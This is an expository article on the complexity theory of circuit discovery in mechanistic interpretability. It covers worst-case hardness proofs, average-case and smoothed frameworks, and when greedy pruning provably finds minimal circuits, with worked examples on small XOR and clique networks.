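# Average-case, smoothed and planted-circuit theories of circuit discovery in neural networks

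## What is circuit discovery, and what would a proof that it is easy have to say?

Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of a neural network that produces a given behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations take place inside trained networks. Many exact versions of the search are NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody expects an efficient algorithm to solve them on every network. Yet simple methods often find useful circuits in trained networks. Perhaps training produces networks on which the search is easy. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would first need an exact definition of "easy".

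### A network small enough to search by hand

A neural network is a function built from simple numerical units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers in the sums are the network's weights, and a unit's output on a particular input is its activation. Training sets the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of training: an architecture, a dataset, an objective that measures performance, and a learning rule that starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to improve the objective.

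Take a hand-built network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and four hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

The network adds up a score $s=h_1+h_2+h_3-2h_4$ and outputs 1 if $s$ is at least 1, otherwise 0.

| $x_1, x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $s$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
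| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is the XOR of the inputs, which is 1 exactly when they differ. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, here the hidden units, run with the rest switched off or held fixed. Ablating a component means switching it off by replacing its activation with zero, its average, or its value on some other input. A circuit is faithful if its output agrees with the full network's on stated inputs, within a stated tolerance.

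With zero ablation and exact agreement on all four inputs, 6 of the 16 possible subsets are faithful. The pair $\{h_1,h_2\}$ is faithful because its score is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and the pair $\{h_3,h_4\}$ is also faithful. No single unit is faithful, so each pair is a minimum circuit, which is a faithful circuit with the fewest possible components. Each pair is also subset-minimal, meaning that removing any nonempty set of its components makes it unfaithful. The triple $\{h_1,h_2,h_4\}$ is faithful too, though $h_4$ is unnecessary. This triple is quasi-minimal, meaning that it contains at least one known component whose removal makes it unfaithful (here $h_1$), while other components may be unnecessary.

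The choice of ablation matters even in a network this small. The average of $h_3$ over the four inputs is 1. If we hold $h_3$ at that average instead of at zero, the triple $\{h_1,h_2,h_4\}$ outputs 1 on the input (0, 0), where the full network outputs 0, so the triple is no longer faithful, although the two pairs are. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) points out that in large models the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

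### How practical methods search

In a language model the components are usually attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) and blocks of ordinary neurons, or else the connections among them. Most methods start from activation patching, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model: one on a normal prompt, one on a prompt altered to remove the relevant information, and one in which the experimenter swaps a single component's activation between the two. The change in the output measures that component's effect. A method called ACDC repeats this greedily. It goes through the connections one at a time and deletes each one whose removal leaves the output within a tolerance, at a cost of one run per candidate. Edge attribution patching saves most of those runs by estimating every effect at once. For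 a connection from $u$ to $v$, Seth and colleagues write the estimate as

$$s(u\to v)=(x_u-x_u')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x_v},$$

where $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are the activations at the source on the normal and altered prompts, and the derivative measures how sensitive the task metric $\mathcal L$ is to what arrives at $v$. The researcher then keeps the connections with the largest scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the saving at one run per connection against a small constant number of forward and backward passes.

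Both ideas work on the XOR network, though the result of one-at-a-time removal depends on the order. Testing the units in the order $h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4$ leaves $\{h_3,h_4\}$. The order $h_4,h_3,h_1,h_2$ leaves a larger set than necessary, $\{h_1,h_2,h_4\}$, because $h_4$ is needed when it is tested and becomes superfluous only after $h_3$ is removed. The average size of a unit's contribution to the score is 1 for $h_3$, 0.5 for $h_4$ and 0.25 for each of the others, so ranking the units by this average and keeping the top two also gives $\{h_3,h_4\}$.

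### The puzzle

Such methods do find circuits in real models. *MechRL* (2026) trained a single policy to remove connections from GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, and the policy recovered a faithful circuit for each of twelve behaviours. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) applied greedy removal to small transformers trained to continue patterns by looking up earlier occurrences. The procedure kept the four units that a textbook construction predicts, plus three helpers. Without the helpers, one circuit's accuracy fell from 0.922 to 0.594.

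However, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that versions of circuit discovery are hard in the worst case. They also offer an explanation for why heuristics such as ACDC still succeed. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some useful properties of minimal ones. If so, the heuristics succeed at an easier task, and their success does not require trained networks to have any special structure. Adolfi and colleagues allowed that trained networks might have structure that makes the general problem easy, but judged that the evidence so far was against it.

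Some of the successes may also be overstated, because a returned circuit is weak evidence that a method has solved the intended problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, returned plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A common way of scoring circuits keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component. Makou and colleagues found that this can make accuracy appear up to 85 percentage points higher than in a test that keeps only the selected connections.

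### Ways of judging an algorithm

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Trying every subset of components takes longer than that, because the number of subsets doubles with each added component. Four hidden units have 16 subsets, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about $2\times10^{43}$.

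NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. If they are right, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives a wrong answer on some inputs, takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, or both (Roughgarden 2020, *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*). An algorithm could still be both correct and fast on other inputs.

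Worst-case analysis judges an algorithm by its poorest performance on any input of a given size. Its great strength is that it needs no assumptions about where inputs come from, but it can be badly pessimistic. Roughgarden's example of clustering, the task of sorting data points into coherent groups, resembles circuit discovery. Nearly all natural ways to pose clustering as an optimisation problem are NP-hard, yet lightweight algorithms regularly find sensible groups in real data. He suggests that clustering may be "hard only when it doesn't matter", because the difficult inputs may contain no meaningful groups anyway.

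Average-case analysis evaluates an algorithm on inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. In circuit discovery, each input is a network together with a question about it, and the distribution they are drawn from is called the instance distribution. The algorithm is allowed to fail on rare draws.

Smoothed analysis combines worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary picks the worst input it can, a little random noise is added, and the analyst measures the expected performance on the noisy input. Spielman and Teng introduced it in 2001, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, to explain why some algorithms work well in practice when worst-case analysis could not account for this and average-case analysis was unconvincing. For a neural network, the noise would be added to the weights.

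Planted analysis inserts a known solution into otherwise random data and tests whether an algorithm can recover it. In the standard example, the solution is a set of mutually connected vertices in a random graph, and the question is how large the set must be for a polynomial-time algorithm to recover it. For circuit discovery, the planted solution would be a circuit placed among random weights.

### The form of the theorem

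Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, treat a problem and a distribution as a single object, a distributional problem, and define success relative to the pair. Adapted to circuits, the theorem wanted has this form. Let $D_n$ be a distribution over networks $M$ of size $n$, let $Q$ be a query such as "return a faithful circuit with at most $k$ components", and let $A$ be an algorithm. Then

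$$\Pr_{M\sim D_n}\big[A(M)\text{ is a correct answer to }Q\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta,$$

and $A$ runs in time polynomial in $n$. Every symbol carries weight, and two theorems of this form can have almost nothing in common.

Training itself defines a distribution $D$ over networks. The architecture, data, objective and learning rule are fixed, the starting weights are drawn at random, and the procedure runs to the end. If the number of training steps is polynomial, this distribution is samplable in Bogdanov and Trevisan's sense, meaning that a polynomial-time program can produce draws from it. But nobody has a description of the resulting weights that is precise enough to prove things about. A theorem about a more tractable distribution, such as independent Gaussian weights, may not apply to trained networks. Spielman and Teng note that in an average-case analysis, a small neighbourhood of any one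 input holds only an exponentially small share of the probability, so all the networks that training ever produces could lie within the fraction $\delta$ on which the algorithm may fail. For an NP-hard query, a proof that covered every distribution at once would imply P = NP, because Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a single, artificial distribution on which good average performance would imply good worst-case performance for every problem in NP.

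NP-hardness of the query does not rule out the theorem, because whether worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness is an open problem. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this question for the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains NP. The best general result it cites shows that if problems in the hierarchy are easy on average, they have worst-case algorithms that run in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, which is still far above polynomial.

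The choice of $Q$ can make the theorem trivial. If any faithful circuit will do, the algorithm can return the whole network, which always agrees with itself. If the query is for a quasi-minimal circuit on one given input, Adolfi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that works on every network of the basic layered type they study, without assuming any distribution. Capping the number of components makes that one-input query NP-hard, and requiring agreement on all possible inputs makes it harder still. The choice of query also matters in the XOR network, where the unit $h_1$ alone is faithful on the single input (1, 0), but agreement on all four inputs takes two units. An interesting theorem has to concern a query that is hard in the worst case, because if the query is easy for every network, training isn't needed to explain why it is easy.

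The theorem must also state $\delta$, the fraction of networks on which the algorithm may fail. A bound of $\delta=0.01$ permits failure on one network in a hundred, and if those are the networks with circuits worth finding, the theorem is of little use. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a stronger guarantee, in which the user chooses any $\delta$ and the running time grows polynomially in $n/\delta$. They also distinguish algorithms that may give wrong answers from errorless ones, which must either be right or report failure. The definition of "faithful" has a separate tolerance, which sets how closely a circuit must match its network.

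### Existence, search and checking

"Circuit discovery is easy" can mean that small faithful circuits exist, that an algorithm can find them quickly, or that someone who already has one can quickly check that it is faithful. Proving one of these claims may not help prove the others.

Existence proofs often work by counting. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a large network has so many subsets of connections that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. When the network's decision has enough margin, nearly the same output means the same decision. The theorem establishes that several faithful circuits with little overlap exist for one task, but it provides no way to find any of them.

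A conjecture in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) covers the existence and checking of explanations, but not the search for them. Under the conjecture, every network with a specified unusual property has a short piece of advice that a polynomial-time verifier will accept, while for 99% of random networks no acceptable advice exists. If the conjecture is true, each unusual network has an explanation that is short and quick to check, but finding it could still be intractable.

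The difficulty of checking a circuit depends on the query. Checking faithfulness on a finite list of inputs takes one run of the circuit and one of the network for each input. This method can't establish faithfulness over a continuous region, because no finite list includes every input in the region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural-network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a property for every input in a region. The paper reports that tiny perturbations break circuits that researchers had tested only on samples.

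Checking that a circuit is the smallest means ruling out every smaller one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same behavior, different mechanism* for GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model must pick the right name to complete a sentence. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if transplanting its activations from another prompt usually made the model give that prompt's answer. They measured all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, and found that the model needs three heads. One successful trio was enough to support "at most three", but to support "no fewer than three" they had to exclude all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs. Brute force remains feasible for a fixed circuit size such as two or three, because the number of candidates grows only polynomially with the number of heads. It stops being feasible when the circuit grows along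 with the network.

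## What do the worst-case hardness results prove?

The hardness theorems of Adolfi and colleagues are about multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Hidden neurons apply ReLU, and a final step turns the output into 0 or 1. A circuit consists of some of the neurons and the connections among them, so leaving a neuron out is equivalent to zero ablation. Every circuit must keep the input and output neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results are also relevant to neuron-level circuit discovery in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons.

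The central problem in these results is the sufficient-circuit query, where "sufficient" means exactly faithful. In the local form, the algorithm receives a network $M$, one input $x$ and a size limit $u$. It must return a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons with $C(x)=M(x)$, or report that none exists. In the global form, $C(x)=M(x)$ must hold for every possible input $x$.

### One input or all inputs

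The local form is in NP because checking a proposed circuit takes one run of the circuit and one of the network. It is also NP-hard, so it is NP-complete. Like any problem in NP, it can be translated in polynomial time into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true/false values that make a logical formula true, and good SAT solvers already exist.

The global form loses the easy check. A network with $m$ binary inputs has $2^m$ input patterns, and one disagreement anywhere disqualifies a circuit. The statement that a small faithful circuit exists now has two quantifiers,

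$$\exists\, C\subseteq M \text{ with } |C|\le u\;\;\; \forall x\in\{0,1\}^m:\;\; C(x)=M(x),$$

where an NP problem has only the first. Problems of this shape, in which a computer can check the final equation in polynomial time, make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global query is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, meaning that it belongs to this class and is as hard as anything in it. Unless $\Sigma_2^p$ equals NP, no efficient translation of the global query into SAT exists.

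The proof starts from a logical formula that is an OR of three-part conditions and is true whatever values its variables take. Deciding whether some $k$ of the conditions are enough to keep the formula always true is known to be $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. The proof builds a network that evaluates the formula with two neurons per condition. An extra neuron forces every faithful circuit to keep all the neurons that read the variables. A faithful circuit can then leave out neurons only by dropping conditions, so a small enough one exists exactly when $k$ conditions suffice.

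### A graph problem written into the weights

The proof that the local query is NP-hard encodes a classic NP-hard problem, deciding whether a graph has a clique of $k$ vertices. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them. Given a graph and a number $k$, the proof builds the following network, in which a neuron's bias is the constant it adds to its weighted sum.

| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Incoming weights |
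|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one | 0 | – |
| Vertex | one per vertex | 0 | 1 from the input neuron |
| Edge | one per edge | −1 | 1 from each of its two endpoints, 0 from other vertices |
| Output | one | $-\left(\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}-1\right)$ | 1 from every edge neuron |

On input 1, every vertex neuron outputs 1. An edge neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1)=1$ if the circuit keeps both of its endpoints and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1)=0$ if it keeps only one. A clique of $k$ vertices has $k(k-1)/2$ edges, and the output neuron's total is positive only if at least that many edge neurons are active. The size limit $u=k(k-1)/2+k+2$ allows for those edge neurons, $k$ vertex neurons, the input and the output.

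For example, a graph with vertices A, B, C and D and edges AB, BC, AC and CD, with $k=3$, gives a network of ten neurons with an output bias of −2 and a circuit size limit of eight. The full network's output total is $4-2=2$, so it outputs 1. The triangle ABC gives a circuit of exactly eight neurons with total $3-2=1$, so it also outputs 1 and is faithful. Any other three edges touch all four vertices, so a circuit built on them needs nine neurons.

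The same counting argument works for every graph with at least $k(k-1)/2$ edges (a graph with fewer has no clique of $k$ vertices). A faithful circuit needs at least $k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons whose endpoints are both in the circuit. That many edges touch at least $k$ vertices, and the size limit allows only $k$, so those vertices form a clique. A polynomial-time algorithm for the circuit query would also solve the clique problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

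The construction uses only weights of 0 and 1, and the zeros must be exact. If the graph has $|V|$ vertices and $|E|$ edges, all but $2|E|$ of the $|V|\times|E|$ weights between the vertex and edge layers must be zero. The output neuron also has very little margin. For $k=100$, it has to distinguish 4,950 active inputs from 4,949. A circuit with one too few active edge neurons has a total of exactly 0, which the proof counts as output 0 but the paper's general definition of a network counts as output 1. The general definition would break the construction, but lowering the output bias by one half fixes it under either convention and puts each case half a unit from the threshold. Whether the hardness survives small random changes to the weights is a question for smoothed analysis.

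The network has many neurons but computes a very simple function, which outputs 1 on input 1 and 0 on input 0. The only difficulty is choosing which neurons to discard.

### The other queries

Related constructions cover other things that researchers want from a circuit. In the table, "open" marks cases that Adolfi and colleagues leave unsettled.

| Query | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
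| Sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Subset-minimal sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | in $\Sigma_2^p$, NP-hard |
| Subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | **polynomial time** | open |
| Number of sufficient circuits of at most $u$ neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Ablation: at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | in $\Sigma_2^p$, NP-hard |
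| Patching: at most $u$ neurons whose activations from another input carry over that input's output | NP-complete | in $\Sigma_2^p$, NP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal patching | **polynomial time** | open |
| Necessary circuit: at most $u$ neurons that overlap every sufficient circuit | in $\Sigma_2^p$, NP-hard | in $\Sigma_2^p$, NP-hard |
| Robustness: no removal of up to $u$ neurons from a given set changes the output | coNP-complete | in $\Pi_2^p$, coNP-hard |
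| Neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another | **polynomial time** | open |

The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. The classes coNP and $\Pi_2^p$ are defined like NP and $\Sigma_2^p$, but with "for all" and "there exists" swapped. The last query in the table is easy because an algorithm can test each neuron separately, whereas most of the others involve choosing a combination.

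Counting matters because a network with many faithful circuits would give a heuristic more chances to find one. In the clique construction, each clique of $k$ vertices corresponds to exactly one faithful circuit within the size limit, so counting the circuits is as hard as counting the cliques. The table includes a hardness result for subset-minimal circuits only when there is a size limit. The next section covers what greedy methods can do without one.

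### Why shallow networks are no easier

An NP-hard problem may still have an algorithm whose running time grows steeply only with some quantity that stays small in practice. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter $k$ if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k)\cdot n^c$, where $f$ is any computable function and $c$ doesn't depend on $k$. Trying every set of $k$ neurons doesn't meet this definition, because it takes about $n^k$ steps. For $n=10{,}000$ and $k=10$, that is about $10^{40}$ steps, while an algorithm that meets the definition by running in $2^k n^2$ steps would need only about $10^{11}$.

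Nobody knows a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding a clique of $k$ vertices. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class W[1], which includes clique-finding. Complexity theorists conjecture that no W[1]-hard problem has such an algorithm, or FPT ≠ W[1], where FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems.

The clique construction also proves W[1]-hardness. However large the graph, the network has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight above 1. The size and width of the circuit and the largest bias depend only on $k$. A fixed-parameter algorithm for the circuit query, with all these quantities as parameters, would therefore also solve clique in fixed-parameter time. Shallow depth doesn't make the problem fixed-parameter tractable, because the algorithm must still choose among many neurons in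 a wide layer. Neither does a small circuit, which is what interpretability researchers hope to find. Bounding both the network's depth and width does, but only because this bounds the number of neurons, so an algorithm can try every subset.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1]. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three literals, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables, for some constant $c>0$. Temper (2025), in *Hardness and The Exponential Time Hypothesis*, presents it as a reasonable assumption from which to derive lower bounds for other problems. The hypothesis implies, among other things, that there is no fixed-parameter algorithm for finding cliques.

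The hypothesis is false. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced AI-written refutations on 26 October 2026, and Lance Fortnow covered OpenAI's two days later in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), *Computational Complexity*). According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time that scales roughly like $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$. For every positive $c$, this is below $2^{cn}$ once $n$ is large enough. With a million variables, though, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is only about 4, so the exponent is still about 250,000.

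The refutation removes one reason to believe that W[1]-hard circuit-discovery queries are intractable, but it doesn't show that they are tractable. The hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], but nobody has proved the converse, so FPT ≠ W[1] may still be true. Some experts had doubted the hypothesis all along, including Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, who describes himself as "a prominent skeptic" of it in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

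The NP-hardness results still stand, because they depend on P ≠ NP and not on the exponential time hypothesis. As the reference article *Exponential time hypothesis* explains, P ≠ NP is compatible with a 3-SAT algorithm that is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. The new algorithm also doesn't automatically speed up exact circuit search. Trying every subset of $n$ neurons takes about $2^n$ runs. Translating the search into 3-SAT requires variables for the network's arithmetic, and $n$ neurons can have about $n^2$ connections. With $n^2$ variables, the new algorithm's time bound is far worse than $2^n$.

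### What "correct on all but a few instances" means

Adolfi and colleagues also rule out five kinds of approximation for the sufficient-circuit query. Two of these are finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum size and finding one within any chosen percentage of it. The proof for the percentage case uses vertex covers, which are sets of vertices that touch every edge of a graph, and it doesn't rule out cruder approximations. Every faithful circuit in that construction keeps at least two neurons per edge, so if every vertex has an edge, the whole network is less than twice the size of the minimum circuit. An algorithm that returned the whole network would therefore be within a factor of two of the minimum on these instances.

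The other three kinds of approximation are a polynomial-time algorithm that is correct on all but a small number of instances, a randomized algorithm that is correct on each instance with high probability, and an algorithm that is always correct and runs in polynomial time with high probability. Adolfi and colleagues state that, under widely believed conjectures, none of the problems they prove hard can be approximated in any of these ways. Their proof is a one-sentence sketch that relies on the problems' NP-hardness and an argument from Wareham's *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022).

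The two kinds with "high probability" in them are still worst-case guarantees, because the probability is over the algorithm's own random choices and the guarantee has to hold for every network. Being correct on "all but a small number of instances" is also a very strict condition, although it sounds more like average-case analysis. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, count the $n$-bit instances that an algorithm gets wrong. If a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem made at most polynomially many errors at each length, P would equal NP. But a polynomial number is a tiny fraction of the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits when $n$ is large. For $n=1{,}000$, the polynomial $n^3$ allows a billion errors among about $10^{301}$ strings. An algorithm that failed on one string in a trillion would make far more errors than that, so the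 theorem doesn't rule it out.

Later results cover larger numbers of errors. If the number stayed below $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for every $\varepsilon>0$, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to one of its lower levels, which most theorists consider very unlikely. Hemaspaandra and Williams use padding to explain why such results can't be extended much further. Appending a long run of 1s to each instance of an NP-hard problem turns a question of $m$ bits into a string of about $m^k$ bits, and the padded problem is still NP-hard. An algorithm can immediately answer "no" to any string without the required run of 1s, so at length $n$ it can be wrong on only about $2^{n^{1/k}}$ of the $2^n$ strings. An NP-hard problem can therefore be easy on all but a vanishing fraction of its instances.

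Counting errors also gives every network equal weight, unlike the distributional definition of Bogdanov and Trevisan. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, but a deterministic training program that starts from a 64-bit random seed can produce at most $2^{64}$ of them. An algorithm could be right on every network the program can produce and wrong on almost all others without contradicting the theorem.

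SAT has this kind of gap between typical and practical instances. Hemaspaandra and Williams report that modern solvers take exponential time on standard random formulas, yet handle a huge variety of industrial ones, including some used in validating parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. They suggest that industrial formulas may be easier because they are compressible: each is generated from a much shorter description of a design. Trained networks are compressible in a loosely similar sense, since the code, the data and the random seed determine the weights. But compressibility alone is probably not enough, because Hemaspaandra and Williams show that a fast algorithm for all highly compressible formulas would make two larger complexity classes equal, and theorists believe those classes are different. A proof about trained networks would need to identify more specific structure.

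### The evidence about trained networks

Adolfi and colleagues give redundancy as an example of structure in trained networks that would be "benevolent" to circuit queries. If many circuits in a network produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one, but the circuits may offer competing explanations of it.

They judge that the evidence is against such structure, based on experiments published in 2024 by Friedman, Shi, Yu and their respective colleagues. By their account, the experiments showed that heuristics often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary, that results vary widely across tasks and settings, and that simplified models can match a network on the tested inputs but differ from it on others.

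The failures of particular heuristics are weak evidence that the underlying problem is hard on trained networks, because a poor algorithm can fail even on easy instances. If methods such as ACDC find quasi-minimal circuits, as Adolfi and colleagues suggest, those circuits would contain unnecessary components whether or not the minimum was easy to find. Circuits can also diverge from the full network on untested inputs because a method that checks faithfulness only on a dataset doesn't ensure it on other inputs.

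Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham made a stronger claim in an earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), where they write that their analyses give lower bounds on the complexity of real-world interpretability queries. This is true for an algorithm that must handle every network, but not necessarily for one that only receives trained networks. In their 2025 paper they are more cautious, and suggest that studying learned weights could supply plausible distributions for a future average-case analysis.

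Researchers could get better evidence by finding exact minimum circuits in trained networks of increasing size and measuring how the running time grows. This is possible for small networks because the local query is in NP, so a SAT solver can do the search. If the running time grows rapidly, that would suggest that training doesn't make the search easy, at least for that kind of solver. Slow growth would suggest that trained networks have some structure that makes the search easier, which would be worth identifying.

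## When does greedy pruning provably find a minimal circuit?

It may be possible to explain why simple methods work on trained networks without using probability, by finding a property of a network that guarantees a simple algorithm is correct on it. One must then check whether trained networks have that property. Hadad and colleagues take this approach to greedy pruning, the one-at-a-time deletion that ACDC uses. Their guarantees depend on what "minimal" means.

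### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Their running example is a network with two binary inputs and six components:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

The network outputs the XOR ($\oplus$) of all six components. Any value XORed with itself is 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs.

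| Kind of faithful circuit | What breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known component | All six components ($v_1$ is essential, $v_6$ is useless) |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any nonempty set of components | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ |
| Minimum | No smaller circuit is faithful | $\{v_1\}$ |

The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is locally minimal because removing $v_2$ alone leaves nothing to cancel $v_3$. Removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $v_1$, which is faithful, so the circuit is not subset-minimal. Hadad and colleagues give $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ as their quasi-minimal example, but it is also locally minimal.

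Researchers sometimes test only local minimality and call it minimality. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, counts a circuit as minimal if patching each of its components separately lowers performance by at least a set amount. A circuit with a cancelling pair could pass this test.

### What each algorithm guarantees

One greedy pass starts from the full network and tests each of its $n$ components once, which takes $n$ faithfulness checks. Later deletions can make a kept component superfluous, as happened to $h_4$ in the first section's XOR network, so a single pass doesn't guarantee even local minimality. Repeating the passes until one deletes nothing does guarantee it, and takes up to $n+(n-1)+\dots+1=n(n+1)/2$ checks.

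Adolfi and colleagues find quasi-minimal circuits with binary search, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ checks. The algorithm puts the components in a fixed order and deletes them in blocks from the front. Deleting nothing preserves faithfulness, and deleting everything is assumed to break it. The algorithm tests a block halfway between the longest one known to preserve faithfulness and the shortest one known to break it, then repeats the step on the remaining gap. When the two blocks differ by one component, that component is a known breaking point of the circuit left after deleting the shorter block. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, binary search needs at most 8 checks, one greedy pass needs 144, and repeated passes need up to 10,440.

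In the six-component example, greedy pruning deletes $v_6$ and then stops at five components, regardless of the order or number of passes, because it never removes both halves of a cancelling pair at once. Binary search returns the whole network if the order is $v_1,\dots,v_6$. With the order $v_2,v_3,v_6,v_4,v_5,v_1$, it deletes the first three together and returns the three-component circuit $\{v_1,v_4,v_5\}$.

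### Monotonicity

Hadad and colleagues identify monotonic faithfulness as a condition that prevents this. Faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, that is, if $C'$ is faithful whenever $C\subseteq C'$ and $C$ is faithful.

Under this condition, one greedy pass always returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose it returned $C$ although some circuit $C'\subsetneq C$ was faithful. Choose a component $c$ in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the algorithm tested $c$, its current circuit contained $C$, so removing $c$ left a circuit that still contained $C'$. By monotonicity that circuit was faithful, so the algorithm would have deleted $c$, which contradicts $c$ being in $C$.

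If faithfulness is monotonic and each check takes polynomial time, greedy pruning finds a subset-minimal circuit in polynomial time. This is a substantial gain because Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find subset-minimal circuits of any size.

Monotonicity doesn't make minimum circuits easy to find. In the clique network of the previous section, adding neurons never lowers the output total on input 1, so faithfulness on that input is monotonic, yet finding a minimum circuit is NP-hard. In the four-vertex example, a greedy pass that starts by deleting the neuron for edge AB ends with nine neurons, but the minimum is eight.

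Hadad and colleagues also prove that a strict definition of faithfulness is monotonic. Under this definition, the circuit must match the network on every input in a region $\mathcal Z$, even when the components outside the circuit are patched with the activations from any single input in a region $\mathcal Z'$ that contains $\mathcal Z$. The proof assumes that activations are closed under concatenation: if one input produces certain values in some components and another input produces certain values in others, then a single input in $\mathcal Z'$ produces both sets of values. A component added to the circuit computes its own value instead of taking a patched one. By closure, some input in $\mathcal Z'$ produces this value together with the remaining patches, so the smaller circuit's faithfulness already covers this case.

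Closure is a strong assumption. In the XOR network from the first section, $h_1$ is positive only when $x_1>x_2$, and $h_2$ is positive only when $x_2>x_1$. Each can be positive on some input, but no input makes both positive. Any network whose components respond to related features is likely to have such incompatible activations.

### Circuits and blocking sets

Monotonicity also gives a way to find minimum circuits, though not always a fast one. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal makes the full network unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. If a circuit contained no member of some blocking set, the network without that set would still contain the circuit, so it would be faithful by monotonicity.

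Conversely, any set of components that contains a member of every blocking set is faithful. If it were not, the components outside it would form a blocking set, and the set contains none of those. A minimum circuit is therefore a smallest set that overlaps every blocking set, known as a minimum hitting set. For example, if a behaviour needs component $a$ and either $b$ or $c$, the minimal blocking sets are $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$, and the minimum circuits are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$.

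The resulting algorithm tests the removal of each component, then every pair, then every triple, and passes the blocking sets it finds to a hitting-set solver. The hitting-set problem is NP-complete, but solvers often handle it well in practice. The size of the solver's answer is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If the answer is faithful, it is a minimum circuit.

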